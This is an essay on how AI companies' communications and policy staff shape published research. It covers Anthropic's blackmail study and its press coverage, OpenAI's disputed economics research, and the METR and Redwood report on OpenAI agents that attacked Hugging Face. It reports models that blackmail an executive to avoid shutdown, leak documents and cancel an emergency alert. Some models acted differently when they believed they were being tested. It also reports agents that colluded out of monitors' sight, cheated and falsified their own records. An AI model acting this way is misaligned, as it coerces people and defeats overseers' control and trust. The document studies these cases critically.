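Less is public about who approves a post. The standards editor is involved, and legal and policy staff help prepare the messaging before a report comes out. Outsiders occasionally review a document too, as METR did with a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude. Communications staff may also see personal writing. When Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character, he wrote a long post about the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which included his views on safety researchers who work at AI companies. He says in it that he showed it to both organizations before publishing and that he speaks only for himself. Showing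 colleagues a draft doesn't mean needing their permission, but someone about to start a job may not feel entirely free to ignore their comments.

### A critic of hype joins the company

Before joining Anthropic, Ritchie was an academic psychologist and then a science writer. His most recent book, *Science Fictions*, is about fraud, bias, negligence and hype in science. He also hosts a podcast, The Studies Show, with the science writer Tom Chivers. They promise to cut through "the spin of overblown scientific press releases," the kind a bad research communications team produces. Ritchie's Bluesky profile lists both "Comms at Anthropic" and "writer and podcaster on bad science."

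In an early episode of The Studies Show, Ritchie played the skeptic for the sake of the debate and questioned Chivers about whether AI might wipe out humanity. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what Ritchie believed then, let alone now. The podcast also carries a disclaimer that the hosts don't speak for their employers.

Ritchie has written a book about how scientists exaggerate, so he should be good at spotting exaggeration in a draft. His job title doesn't show whether he has the authority to get it removed. He also co-wrote Anthropic's best-known safety paper, the 2025 study of AI blackmail, with seven others. Involving a communications specialist while a paper is being written probably makes it clearer, but it also gives the person who explains the result to outsiders a personal stake in it.

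### The blackmail study

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test set in an invented company, where the model read emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* reported that the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, but objected that the researchers had designed the situation to produce this response. Fortune (2025) agreed that the test was "highly contrived" but said it still showed that the model could plan something unethical when it had no ethical options.

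In June, Anthropic and outside collaborators published a larger study of what they called agentic misalignment. The term covers cases in which an AI agent (a model that can take actions such as sending email) chooses to do harm to achieve its goals. They tested 16 models from Anthropic and other developers. In the main scenario, the model worked for a fictional company whose plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal. It learned from the company's email that it would be shut down at 5 p.m. and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair. VentureBeat quotes the message in which Claude threatened to send the details to Johnson's wife and the board unless he canceled the shutdown.

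News reports gave these rates for eight of the models:

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | Main |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% | Main |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | Main |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% | Main |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | Main |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% | Adapted |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% | Adapted |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% | Adapted |

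In one variation of the scenario, some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even though their goals didn't conflict with the company's. Instructions not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In another test, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time. In the most extreme test, most models canceled an emergency alert and left an executive to die.

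The researchers were open about the study's limits. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals*, quotes them as saying they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm," whereas real workplaces usually offer other options. They called the emergency scenario "extremely contrived." They had also left out safeguards such as human monitoring and knew of no case of agentic misalignment in real use.

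When the researchers asked Claude to judge whether the situation was real, it attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it decided the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it thought it was being tested. Tests could therefore underestimate how often models misbehave in real use. But both rates are far below the 96% figure, so asking the question seems to have changed Claude's behavior a great deal.

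The study is good evidence that models from several companies would attempt blackmail under heavy pressure in a simulation. It can't show how often they would do so in an ordinary office, and it doesn't claim to.

### What the coverage kept

Nolan's report for Fortune included the most important caveat by quoting the researchers at length on how few choices the models had. But it also called DeepSeek-R1's 79% "the lowest" rate, when it was the lowest only among the five models in one of Anthropic's charts. A reader would conclude that every model tested attempted blackmail in at least three-quarters of runs.

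VentureBeat used stronger language, writing that models had "deliberately" chosen harm and that the results suggested current AI systems lack fundamental ethical boundaries. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a few extreme simulations. It also left out the lowest rates. Yet it had some of the best caveats, because its reporter interviewed two authors. Benjamin Wright of Anthropic said the test had no monitoring, which could well prevent such harm. Aengus Lynch, an outside collaborator, answered "No" to a question about risks to businesses at the time, because permission barriers stopped most AI systems from acting as the models had in the study.

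A third report, *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, included the low rates for o3, o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. It suggested that the two OpenAI models might have done better because OpenAI trained them to consider its safety rules before answering. This may be the most useful part of the study for anyone trying to fix the problem, but the other two reports omit it. The headline is the most accurate of the three in referring to "most" models, but like Nolan's, it doesn't mention that the blackmail happened in a simulation.

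Later accounts left out more detail. An eWeek article by Harvey (2025), *When AI Goes Rogue*, had the page title "Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be" and said that every major model tested "did the same thing." However, Llama 4 Maverick attempted no blackmail until the researchers adapted the scenario. A commentary on the website of LawAI, a legal research group, said that the best behaved of five models from five companies had a blackmail rate of 79%. Salib (2025) wrote in Lawfare that essentially every model was willing to attempt blackmail, espionage "and even murder."

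Anthropic published the caveats, but it also published a chart of five models with rates from 79% to 96%, and writers in a hurry took their numbers from the chart. Adding o4-mini's 1% to the chart would have made that mistake much harder, though it would have needed a note about the different scenario.

The result also spread because it involved blackmail, which Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, called "one of the most entertaining details" in the system card. A headline about "all AI models" harms Anthropic less than one about Claude, so its press officers had little reason to ask for a correction.

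### The follow-up, from technical post to headline

In May 2026 Anthropic published an account of how it had dealt with the problem. The changes between versions are easier to follow this time. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is the researchers' technical post. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* is a shorter version for the company's main site. The company also posted a summary on X.

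No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had attempted blackmail in this test. The researchers first trained a model on scenarios much like the test, but in one experiment this reduced bad behavior across three tests only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons for refusing brought it down to about 3%. Training on examples in which Claude advised a person with an ethical dilemma worked just as well with far less data, though these examples looked much less like the test.

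Both posts warn that training a model on near-copies of a test may not improve its behavior elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues add that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general, a consequence the company's post omits. They also disclose that Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, this way. The main text of the company's post mentions this only for Sonnet 4.5, but the run of perfect scores it reports starts with Haiku 4.5. The first perfect score is therefore weaker evidence than a reader of the company's post would think.

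Anthropic does keep a much more serious caveat in the shorter post, acknowledging that its audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take "catastrophic autonomous action."

The explanation of the cause changed more. Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame gaps in Anthropic's safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. In other situations, Claude fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, most likely including science fiction about dangerous AI. On X, Anthropic began with that text, naming the original source as internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation," and then said that its later training hadn't made the behavior better or worse. Gulf News quotes both statements, but its headline, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic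 says*, mentions only the first and leaves out Anthropic's training.

The improvement on the blackmail test was real, but it didn't show how newer models behave in general. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found other failures in simulations of newer models from several companies, including secretly changing code and helping to hide fraud. They warn that the rates they report shouldn't be used to rank the models, because they went looking for such failures.

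### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics of Anthropic argue that warnings about its own models are a form of advertising. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a political version of the charge in 2025, after Jack Clark wrote an essay comparing AI models to a hammer that announces it is a hammer. Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," as quoted by Ingram in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*. Regulatory capture here means frightening governments into passing rules that hold back smaller competitors.

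Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a good answer to the charge that the company wanted to burden startups. According to 404 Media, he argued that Anthropic didn't support SB 53, a California AI safety law, until it exempted all but the biggest developers. If Anthropic had wanted to burden startups, it would have had no reason to wait for that exemption.

The commercial version of the charge is harder to answer. According to 404 Media, many of the industry's critics think such warnings are self-serving because they make the companies seem more valuable and powerful. Fortune (2026) argued that Amodei's warnings had worked on one audience, mainly engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors. In On the Media's *How Anthropic Became Holier Than Thou*, the technology journalist Brian Merchant discussed how the company had established itself as the "ethical AI company,"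 an image that seemed to be paying off in a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

This argument can hold even if the researchers believe every word of a paper, because the company may still give the most publicity to faults that make its models look powerful. Blackmail is one of those faults, since a model has to be capable to find a secret in a pile of emails, see its value and write a persuasive threat before a 5 p.m. deadline. The timing of the June study also helped Anthropic, which could show after a month of headlines about Claude that its competitors' models resorted to blackmail too. But testing other models was also the obvious next step for a scientist, so the timing fits either a scientific or a reputational motive.

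The main reply is that keeping quiet would be worse. Shortly after the Claude Opus 4 system card came out, Goldman argued in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (2025) that people also need to understand what such behavior means. Businesses were starting to give AI agents access to their email, and without the study some might have learned about the risk from an accident. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that developers work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so they are often warning about progress that outsiders can't yet see. Punishing disclosure is also dangerous, because if the company that publishes a full safety report gets the blackmail headlines and a more secretive competitor gets none, other companies will learn to publish less.

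In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), Amodei also wrote that people distrust AI because they distrust companies and governments in general, and that "a glitzy marketing campaign" wouldn't change this. He thought the fairest criticism was that AI companies hadn't yet delivered the benefits they promised. But he was mainly answering people who thought the warnings had damaged AI's image. A warning that impresses investors might well put off the public, so his answer mostly doesn't address the charge that the warnings serve a commercial purpose.

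A sincere company and a cynical one might both have published the blackmail study, so the study alone isn't enough to judge Anthropic's sincerity. Cases in which the two kinds of company would behave differently are more useful.

One possible way to judge a warning is by how much it costs the company. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a powerful new model, Mythos, but didn't release it to the public, partly because it was so good at getting around cybersecurity defenses, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). Holding back a product costs money, which counts in the company's favor. But Anthropic released a version only two months later, and the delay had brought the model a lot of attention.

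Outsiders can also test the claim behind a warning. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* describes an experiment by the security expert Stanislav Fort, in which eight existing models all found a software flaw that Anthropic had presented as evidence of Mythos's abilities. The result weakens that evidence, though a flaw is easier to find once somebody knows it's there. A fairer comparison would give Mythos and the cheaper models the same unexamined software. The blackmail study is easier for outsiders to test, because Anthropic released its methods.

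The blackmail warning has also gained some support since then. In June 2025 the researchers had seen no similar behavior in real use. A year later, Lynch and colleagues could cite an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer to pressure him into accepting its code. This was one incident and a different kind of coercion, but it was much closer to the 2025 scenario than many skeptics would have expected.

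The most telling cases may be faults that make a product look worse without making it look powerful. When the Mythos-class model came out in June 2026, Anthropic was quietly downgrading some user requests, and it changed course after critics objected. This counts against the company, because customers had an obvious interest in knowing and disclosure would not have made the model look impressive. In its favor, Anthropic has published a report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use.

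On this evidence, the blackmail study was a legitimate warning and also good publicity. The remaining criticism about marketing is mostly about which findings Anthropic promotes and which it leaves in a technical appendix. Anthropic could help outsiders judge this by publishing a list of every safety test it runs on a new model, including the dull ones and those that found nothing, and a record of which results it pitched to journalists.

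## OpenAI: a dispute over publishing unwelcome findings

The dispute at OpenAI is about research that may never have been published, whereas Anthropic's critics could read the blackmail study and argue about how the company had presented it. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research on the harm AI might do, such as replacing workers, and that at least two of its economic researchers had left. OpenAI denied suppressing research.

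### The farewell message and the memo

OpenAI's economic researchers study how people use ChatGPT and what AI does to jobs and productivity. They used to belong to a policy research team under Miles Brundage. When Brundage left in October 2024, OpenAI disbanded that team and moved the economists under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, according to Fortune (2024).

Tom Cunningham, one of the economists, left in September 2025 after sending colleagues a farewell message. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm." Other outlets made the claim stronger. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* left out the tension and wrote that the team was "pretty much functioning" as an advocacy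 arm. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, changed "advocacy" to "propaganda," which rules out the possibility, left open by eWeek's account, that the team was still doing honest research.

Soon afterward Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the concerns in a Slack message. Kwon said the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects. But because OpenAI releases AI as well as studying it, Kwon argued, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes," so the company should also "build solutions."

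OpenAI spokesperson Rob Friedlander told Wired that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the work covered disruptions as well as benefits. His account and the complaint could both be true, since a company can hire more economists and study more subjects while becoming more selective about which conclusions it releases.

### Documents and anonymous testimony

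Some of this evidence is much firmer than the rest. Cunningham's public résumé and METR staff biography, *Tom Cunningham*, both confirm the change of job. Wired's reporters saw Kwon's message themselves but learned of the farewell message from sources.

| Evidence | Where it comes from | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR in 2025 | Résumé and METR biography | The departure, but not the reason for it |
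| Kwon's message | Wired saw it | OpenAI wanted solutions as well as research |
| Friedlander's statement | Named spokesperson | OpenAI's position |
| Cunningham's farewell message | Wired's sources | One researcher's view of the team |
| Growing reluctance to publish bad news | Four unnamed sources | A complaint that several people shared |
| More and more work that glorifies OpenAI's technology | One unnamed economist who had worked with the company | One person's opinion |

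eWeek, Gizmodo and Landymore all link the second departure to the dispute, but none of them names or quotes the person who left. None of the three articles identifies a paper that OpenAI blocked, delayed or rewrote, so an outsider can't tell whether review stopped a sound finding or a weak one. Four sources are better than one, but they may know each other, and employees who are satisfied have little reason to contact a reporter.

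According to METR's biography, Cunningham co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT. This is probably the September 2025 report, led by Chatterji, that Landymore found "suspiciously glowing," so it is hard to dismiss Cunningham as someone who simply disliked good news about AI.

Two other former employees made related complaints under their own names. Brundage wrote in a public farewell post that OpenAI's work was "reviewed from so many different angles" that it had become hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He was describing a burdensome review process, but not necessarily one that targets unwelcome findings.

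The other, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on AI governance at OpenAI and quit in April 2024. He was free to speak because he had refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his claims of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and of an "increasing amount of influence by the communications and lobbying wings" over what was fit to publish.

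Kokotajlo's is the only one of these complaints that specifically blames communications staff. It concerns a different subject from Cunningham's and came more than a year earlier. Kokotajlo was also a strong critic of the company, and the article gives no example of a paper that those staff stopped. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" crucial, but did not address who reviews research.

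According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticized the company.

These accounts, from different teams over about two years, make it likely that publication review at OpenAI had become slow and that reviewers were paying attention to the company's image. They don't establish that anyone suppressed a particular finding about jobs.

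In April 2025, seven current and former scientists made similar complaints to the Financial Times about Google DeepMind's stricter review, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company held back both research that made its own models look weak and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The latter suggests that image was not its only concern, and the scientists said the main motive was protecting DeepMind's lead over competitors. DeepMind told the Financial Times that it remained committed to advancing research and that its teams could still publish under the new policies. Like OpenAI's statement, this does not contradict the complaint, because a company can publish hundreds of papers and still hold back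 unwelcome findings.

### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI has published a good deal about jobs since Wired's story. The most important example is *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, April 2026), a report that sorts 921 occupations by whether AI can do much of the work, whether demand would grow enough to keep the same number of workers busy if AI made the work cheaper, and whether the job needs a person anyway for legal, physical or emotional reasons.

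| Group | Share of US jobs | Expected effect | Change in unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | AI could do much of the work with far less human involvement | +0.3 points |
| Will reorganize | 24% | People remain necessary, but employment may fall | +0.3 points |
| Grow with AI | 12% | Employment could rise | +0.3 points |
| Less immediate change | 46% | Little change in the short term | +0.6 points |

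The report shows that OpenAI is willing to discuss job losses. The first two groups make up 42% of US jobs, and Richmond says that employment could fall in both. The report also includes the caveat that the groups are "not job-loss forecasts," which is fair because unemployment has so far risen most in the group that should be least affected.

The presentation is more comforting than the numbers. "Jobs that will reorganize" is a mild name for a group that may employ fewer people. OpenAI's web summary, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), begins with reasons an occupation might survive even if AI can do many of its tasks. OpenAI let Axios see the research before other outlets, and Axios published *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026). The article was more balanced than its headline and stated plainly that employment could shrink in the 24% group.

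Kollmeyer wrote in *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* that "just 18%" of jobs were at relatively higher risk, and that even among those, reorganization or expansion was more likely than outright losses. The second claim is wrong. Richmond says reorganization or expansion is more likely for many of the jobs in which AI can do a large share of the tasks. The 18% are the remaining jobs, which, according to the report, have neither a strong need for a person nor enough extra demand to protect employment.

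A good editor could have prevented another mistake. Axios reported that people in the riskiest jobs used AI on three times as many relevant tasks as people in safer ones. But OpenAI doesn't know its users' occupations. It matched ChatGPT conversations to tasks, then matched the tasks to jobs, so a café owner who asks for help with the accounts counts toward bookkeepers' use of AI. The method section explains this, but the report's key takeaways include the claim that ChatGPT "is used about 3x more" in those jobs, and few readers would guess what that means. The report also gives the number of jobs it covers as 153.7 million on one page and 147.9 million on the next.

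The answers to the second question, about demand, came from OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.4. They help determine whether a job that AI can largely do belongs in the growing group or in one of the two that may shrink. Richmond calls these estimates rough and the least directly observed part of the framework. They may be reasonable, but OpenAI has a stake in the answer, so outside economists should check them.

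OpenAI's other publications on work in 2026 include:

- **A survey of workers.** In OpenAI's *AI at Work, Spring 2026* (2026), the company's policy newsletter combined the April framework with a survey of 5,060 people. Workers in the riskier jobs were no more worried about losing them than most other workers, but they wanted more control over how their employers use AI.
- **A European version of the jobs report.** The chief economist wrote in OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU* that the company was launching it to coincide with a trip to Brussels to meet policymakers. The American report's "higher automation risk" becomes "higher-automation-potential" here, and the web summary is titled OpenAI's *Mapping Europe’s AI Workforce Opportunity*.
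- **A study of changing jobs.** OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) looks at people who use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, and which of those tasks become a regular part of their work.
- **Data for outside researchers.** OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) accompanied data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries.
- **A study of freelancers.** With the freelance marketplace Upwork, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

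In OpenAI's post *The “How” and “Why”*, the economists also explain how they choose topics. They list layoffs among their subjects and say their job is to "measure and inform, but not overclaim." The post doesn't cover who approves their papers or what happens when an executive objects to one.

This record disproves the strongest accusation, that OpenAI won't publish anything about lost jobs, but bad news could still need more approvals or get a softer title. All of it appeared after Wired's story, which may have made the company more willing to publish. OpenAI has also disclosed safety failures, including its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, but it could still be slow to release a discouraging economics paper.

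The October data release could do the most to settle the dispute, because outside economists can now look for patterns that OpenAI's own economists haven't reported. But they can only use what OpenAI chose to release, and the data cover consumers' use of ChatGPT, so studying the companies that buy OpenAI's products would require other records.

### Who answers to whom

According to Wired, as summarized by Gizmodo, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Global affairs deals with governments and public policy. Lehane earned the nickname "master of disaster" for his crisis work under President Bill Clinton and later advised Airbnb and Coinbase.

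OpenAI's economists may choose safer research questions without being asked to, even if nobody ever blocks a paper. Their boss's boss, Lehane, handles lobbying, and his success depends partly on persuading officials that AI is good for their economies. A study that finds heavy job losses would make that harder, and the economists know that he will decide on next year's budget and promotions.

OpenAI's website lists the April, June and September reports under "Global Affairs," the October data under "Research" and the freelance study under "Company." These categories suggest that OpenAI regards much of its economic research as part of its conversation with governments, though they don't show who approved the work.

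Hannah Wong, the chief communications officer, left in January 2026, after Cunningham had quit and Wired's story had appeared, so the vacancy can't explain the dispute. Lehane also ran communications until OpenAI found a successor, as Forlini reported. If Chatterji still reported to Lehane, for ten months one executive supervised the economists, the people who lobbied with their findings and the people who explained those findings to the press. A communications manager who thought the company was suppressing a paper would have had to appeal to someone above Lehane to have him overruled.

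Umoh (2026) reports in *OpenAI is facing a communications challenge* that OpenAI considered having its next communications chief report to either the president, Greg Brockman, or the chief marketing officer, a job that was also vacant. The choice affects research because a communications department under marketing would mainly exist to help sell products. Its head would also hear about difficult findings later and have less standing to object.

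In November OpenAI chose the first option and hired Jill Hazelbaker from Uber as chief corporate affairs officer, reporting to Brockman. She was due to start in early December. The company told Bloomberg that the role was new and broader than a typical communications chief's. It covers communications, reputation, the corporate brand, social media, partnerships and public trust, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’*.

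The appointment takes communications away from the executive in charge of lobbying. Economic research isn't among the new role's announced duties, so the economists' position may not have changed. Hazelbaker could use direct access to Brockman, OpenAI's president, to warn him that hiding a study would do more damage than publishing it, but could just as easily persuade him to delay the study until after OpenAI sells shares to the public.

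A remark by Altman suggests how difficult the first conversation might be. According to Umoh, he has described public misunderstanding of the company's safety work as a sign that "we've done a bad job of communicating." That is sometimes true, but people who understand the company's approach may still object to it. An executive who treats every objection as a misunderstanding will tend to see an unwelcome finding as a publicity problem too.

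### Should communications and policy staff have a say?

There are good reasons to show communications staff a paper before it comes out. OpenAI's economists work with private conversations, so somebody has to check that no table identifies a user or a business customer. A paper may also reveal an unreleased product, a partner's secrets or a method of attack that still works. A company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to be careful about what it tells the public. Security and legal staff are better judges of most of these risks, but communications staff often notice them first because they read everything.

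They also catch unclear wording that specialists miss. Someone who answers reporters' questions every day would probably have asked what "used about 3x more" meant. Policy staff know which figures officials will quote and can ask for a clearer definition before a minister misstates one. Bill Margaritis, who ran communications at FedEx for 15 years, told Fortune that the head of communications should be an "early warning system" for the company. The head of communications can't do that if they first learn about a study from the newspaper.

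Kwon's argument goes further and suggests that a company with OpenAI's influence should do something about the problems it finds. That is a good reason to publish a proposed remedy alongside a finding, but not to withhold the finding until there is a remedy. Withholding it would keep the problems nobody knows how to solve secret the longest, and governments most need to hear about those.

The main objection to giving these staff a say is that selection can mislead the public even when every published paper is accurate. Suppose a developer's economists complete ten equally good studies, five showing that AI creates jobs and five showing that it destroys them. Reviewers approve all five studies that show job creation but only two that show job losses. However well those seven papers are edited, outsiders will conclude that the evidence favors job creation five to two, when it is evenly split.

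Outsiders can't easily correct it either, because a developer has usage data that nobody else has. If a university hides a result, another university can often repeat the study. Much of the damage also goes unrecorded, because researchers who expect a fight may never propose the study. The company can then truthfully say that it has blocked nothing.

Suppression can also hurt the company. Since Wired's story, readers have had reason to doubt OpenAI's favorable findings, including the sound ones. The economists' findings are useful to the lobbyists only if officials believe the economists were free to report unfavorable ones.

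Communications and policy staff should probably be able to comment on wording and timing by a deadline, but the decision should rest with someone who isn't responsible for the company's image. A veto should be limited to security, privacy and legal problems, with the reason given in writing. Researchers would still face pressure because they work for the company, but anyone who wanted to stop a paper because it was embarrassing would have to find a better reason. Publishing an annual count of the papers delayed or stopped by each kind of objection would let outsiders check whether the system worked. OpenAI's published account of its economic research doesn't include one.

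### What a staff writer can do

Suppose a writer at a developer has drafted an explainer of a new study, which found that companies using the developer's model hired fewer customer service workers the following year. A policy executive puts the study on hold. (This example is invented.)

The writer should first find out, preferably in writing, who made the decision and why. Many objections can be resolved. If the study might expose a customer, the researchers can combine the figures for several companies. If the statistics look weak, an economist outside the policy department can check them. If the timing is bad, the writer can ask for a publication date. If the executive says the company should offer solutions as well as problems, the writer can draft a paragraph about what the company is doing for the affected workers and propose publishing it with the findings.

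If the executive simply doesn't like the result, a writer has little power to get it published. The researchers have more, especially if they complain to the head of research together. The writer and the researchers may also be able to go to a board committee or an internal complaints line.

Writers have more control over what they write next. A month later, the same executive may ask for a post titled "Our research shows that AI helps companies hire," based on a survey of 300 managers. The writer knows about the other study and should refuse that title. "Most managers in our survey expect to hire more people" would be accurate, but the post would still mislead readers if it left out the company's best evidence on hiring, and the writer may have to decline the whole assignment. This would be especially awkward in a job like OpenAI's safety research communications role, whose duties include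 keeping launches in line with the company's priorities.

Leaking the study would probably break a confidentiality agreement, and it may expose customers' data or colleagues who trusted the writer. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks from AI, but it almost certainly wouldn't cover someone who leaked a study of hiring in customer service. It would be safer to talk to a lawyer before leaking anything, and not on a work computer.

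The last option is to leave, as Cunningham and Brundage did. Brundage's farewell post is a useful model because he told the public that review had become a burden without revealing unpublished work. Cunningham's message was internal, so the public knows it only from other people's descriptions, which grew harsher as they spread. A departing writer who wants outsiders to understand the problem accurately would do better to publish a short, careful statement under their own name.

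## METR and Redwood at OpenAI: reporting under a company's terms

Outside researchers have no AI company executive who can hold up their papers, but they usually need the company's permission to see what happened inside it, and the company can set conditions. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a report on OpenAI under terms that included a redaction right, which let OpenAI delete any nonpublic information before publication. METR and Redwood wrote the text and stand by its conclusions, but OpenAI's comments on the drafts changed some of the wording.

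The report was about an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other found a way to exchange messages and worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face's servers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI took about a week to find out its own agents were responsible.

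### What the agreement allowed

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the work of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and started that evening. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days at its offices but invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

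METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free computing credits to analyze the data with OpenAI's models. It could probably have paid for the credits itself, since it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months, according to METR's *Updates*. But only OpenAI could provide the internal records, and its influence over the project came mostly from controlling access to them.

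The agreement covered June 26 to July 13 and seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations in a public post the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behavior. It was a reasonable question, though also the one most likely to give OpenAI an excuse. The investigators found that impossible tasks had pushed agents toward cheating.

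The investigators couldn't examine several questions METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. They also couldn't examine OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix them. OpenAI staff had already said at Black Hat, a security conference, that agents had been using unapproved message boards since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13. Both fell outside the dates the investigation covered. The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access even for its own researchers.

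### Redactions and rewording

OpenAI agreed from the start that METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. Nearly all the evidence came from OpenAI's records, so in principle it could remove almost every new finding.

The authors' main protection was a statement on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them describe the gap, they could have changed that statement to warn readers. Readers still have to trust the authors' judgment of what was important.

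Many of the redactions are visible. OpenAI removed details of how it had trained and used the main model, for example, and part of some agents' names. The authors' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The authors paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets, which lets readers distinguish them from the agents' own words. Within a paraphrase, angle brackets mark any phrase the authors weren't sure they had understood.

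A few redactions make the analysis harder to check. The researchers calculated that technical resets had erased 7.5% of what the agents did after finding the message board. They considered this too high and gave an estimate of 3% to 4% in the main text, but OpenAI removed their reasons. Outside readers therefore can't tell whether the correction was sound, though the difference is too small to affect the main findings.

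Readers can allow for a missing number because a note marks the gap, but changes to the wording are much harder to see. The authors disclosed that they had made "edits to structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's feedback, but not which passages they had edited, so readers can't allow for a deleted adjective or a paragraph moved from, say, page 2 to page 40.

In a footnote, the authors explained some of the pressure they had felt. METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the authors knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They wrote that this had affected their "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. The disclosure is unusually candid, but readers can't tell from it how large the effect was.

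OpenAI responded to drafts four times, on August 2, 12, 20 and 24, and the report came out on August 26. These exchanges gave the company repeated chances to influence the text, but they also made the report much better. In the first draft, the authors warned that they had seen too little data to reach confident conclusions. In the second, they warned that they might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the authors' check on a larger sample, found that the authors' set of about 285 transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and collected a much more complete set of about 1,200. The authors learned only then that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records.

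### Two reports and a thread

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It drew on the outside authors' work and had read their drafts, so it could prepare its account knowing what theirs would contain. The outside authors didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

According to Forlini, OpenAI's 37-page report covers the whole period from before the attack to the days after it, including the failure of the company's monitoring and the changes it has made since. OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The 91-page METR and Redwood report is mostly about how the agents cooperated and why, which left OpenAI to investigate its own conduct. The company's account is unflattering in places, but the outside investigators had no authority to check it.

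The reports also read very differently. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary, describes the company's report as corporate and criticizes it for including almost none of the models' own reasoning. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report also left out the prompt researchers had given the agents. The METR and Redwood report, by contrast, follows individual agents by name and quotes one that had just discovered the others: "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board."

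Quotations like this help readers understand what happened, but they can also mislead. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small role in the attack, to find and summarize the interesting parts. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and warned that its summaries might make the agents look more impressive, or less deceptive, than they were. A writer choosing the best stories from those summaries could easily pass on any distortion.

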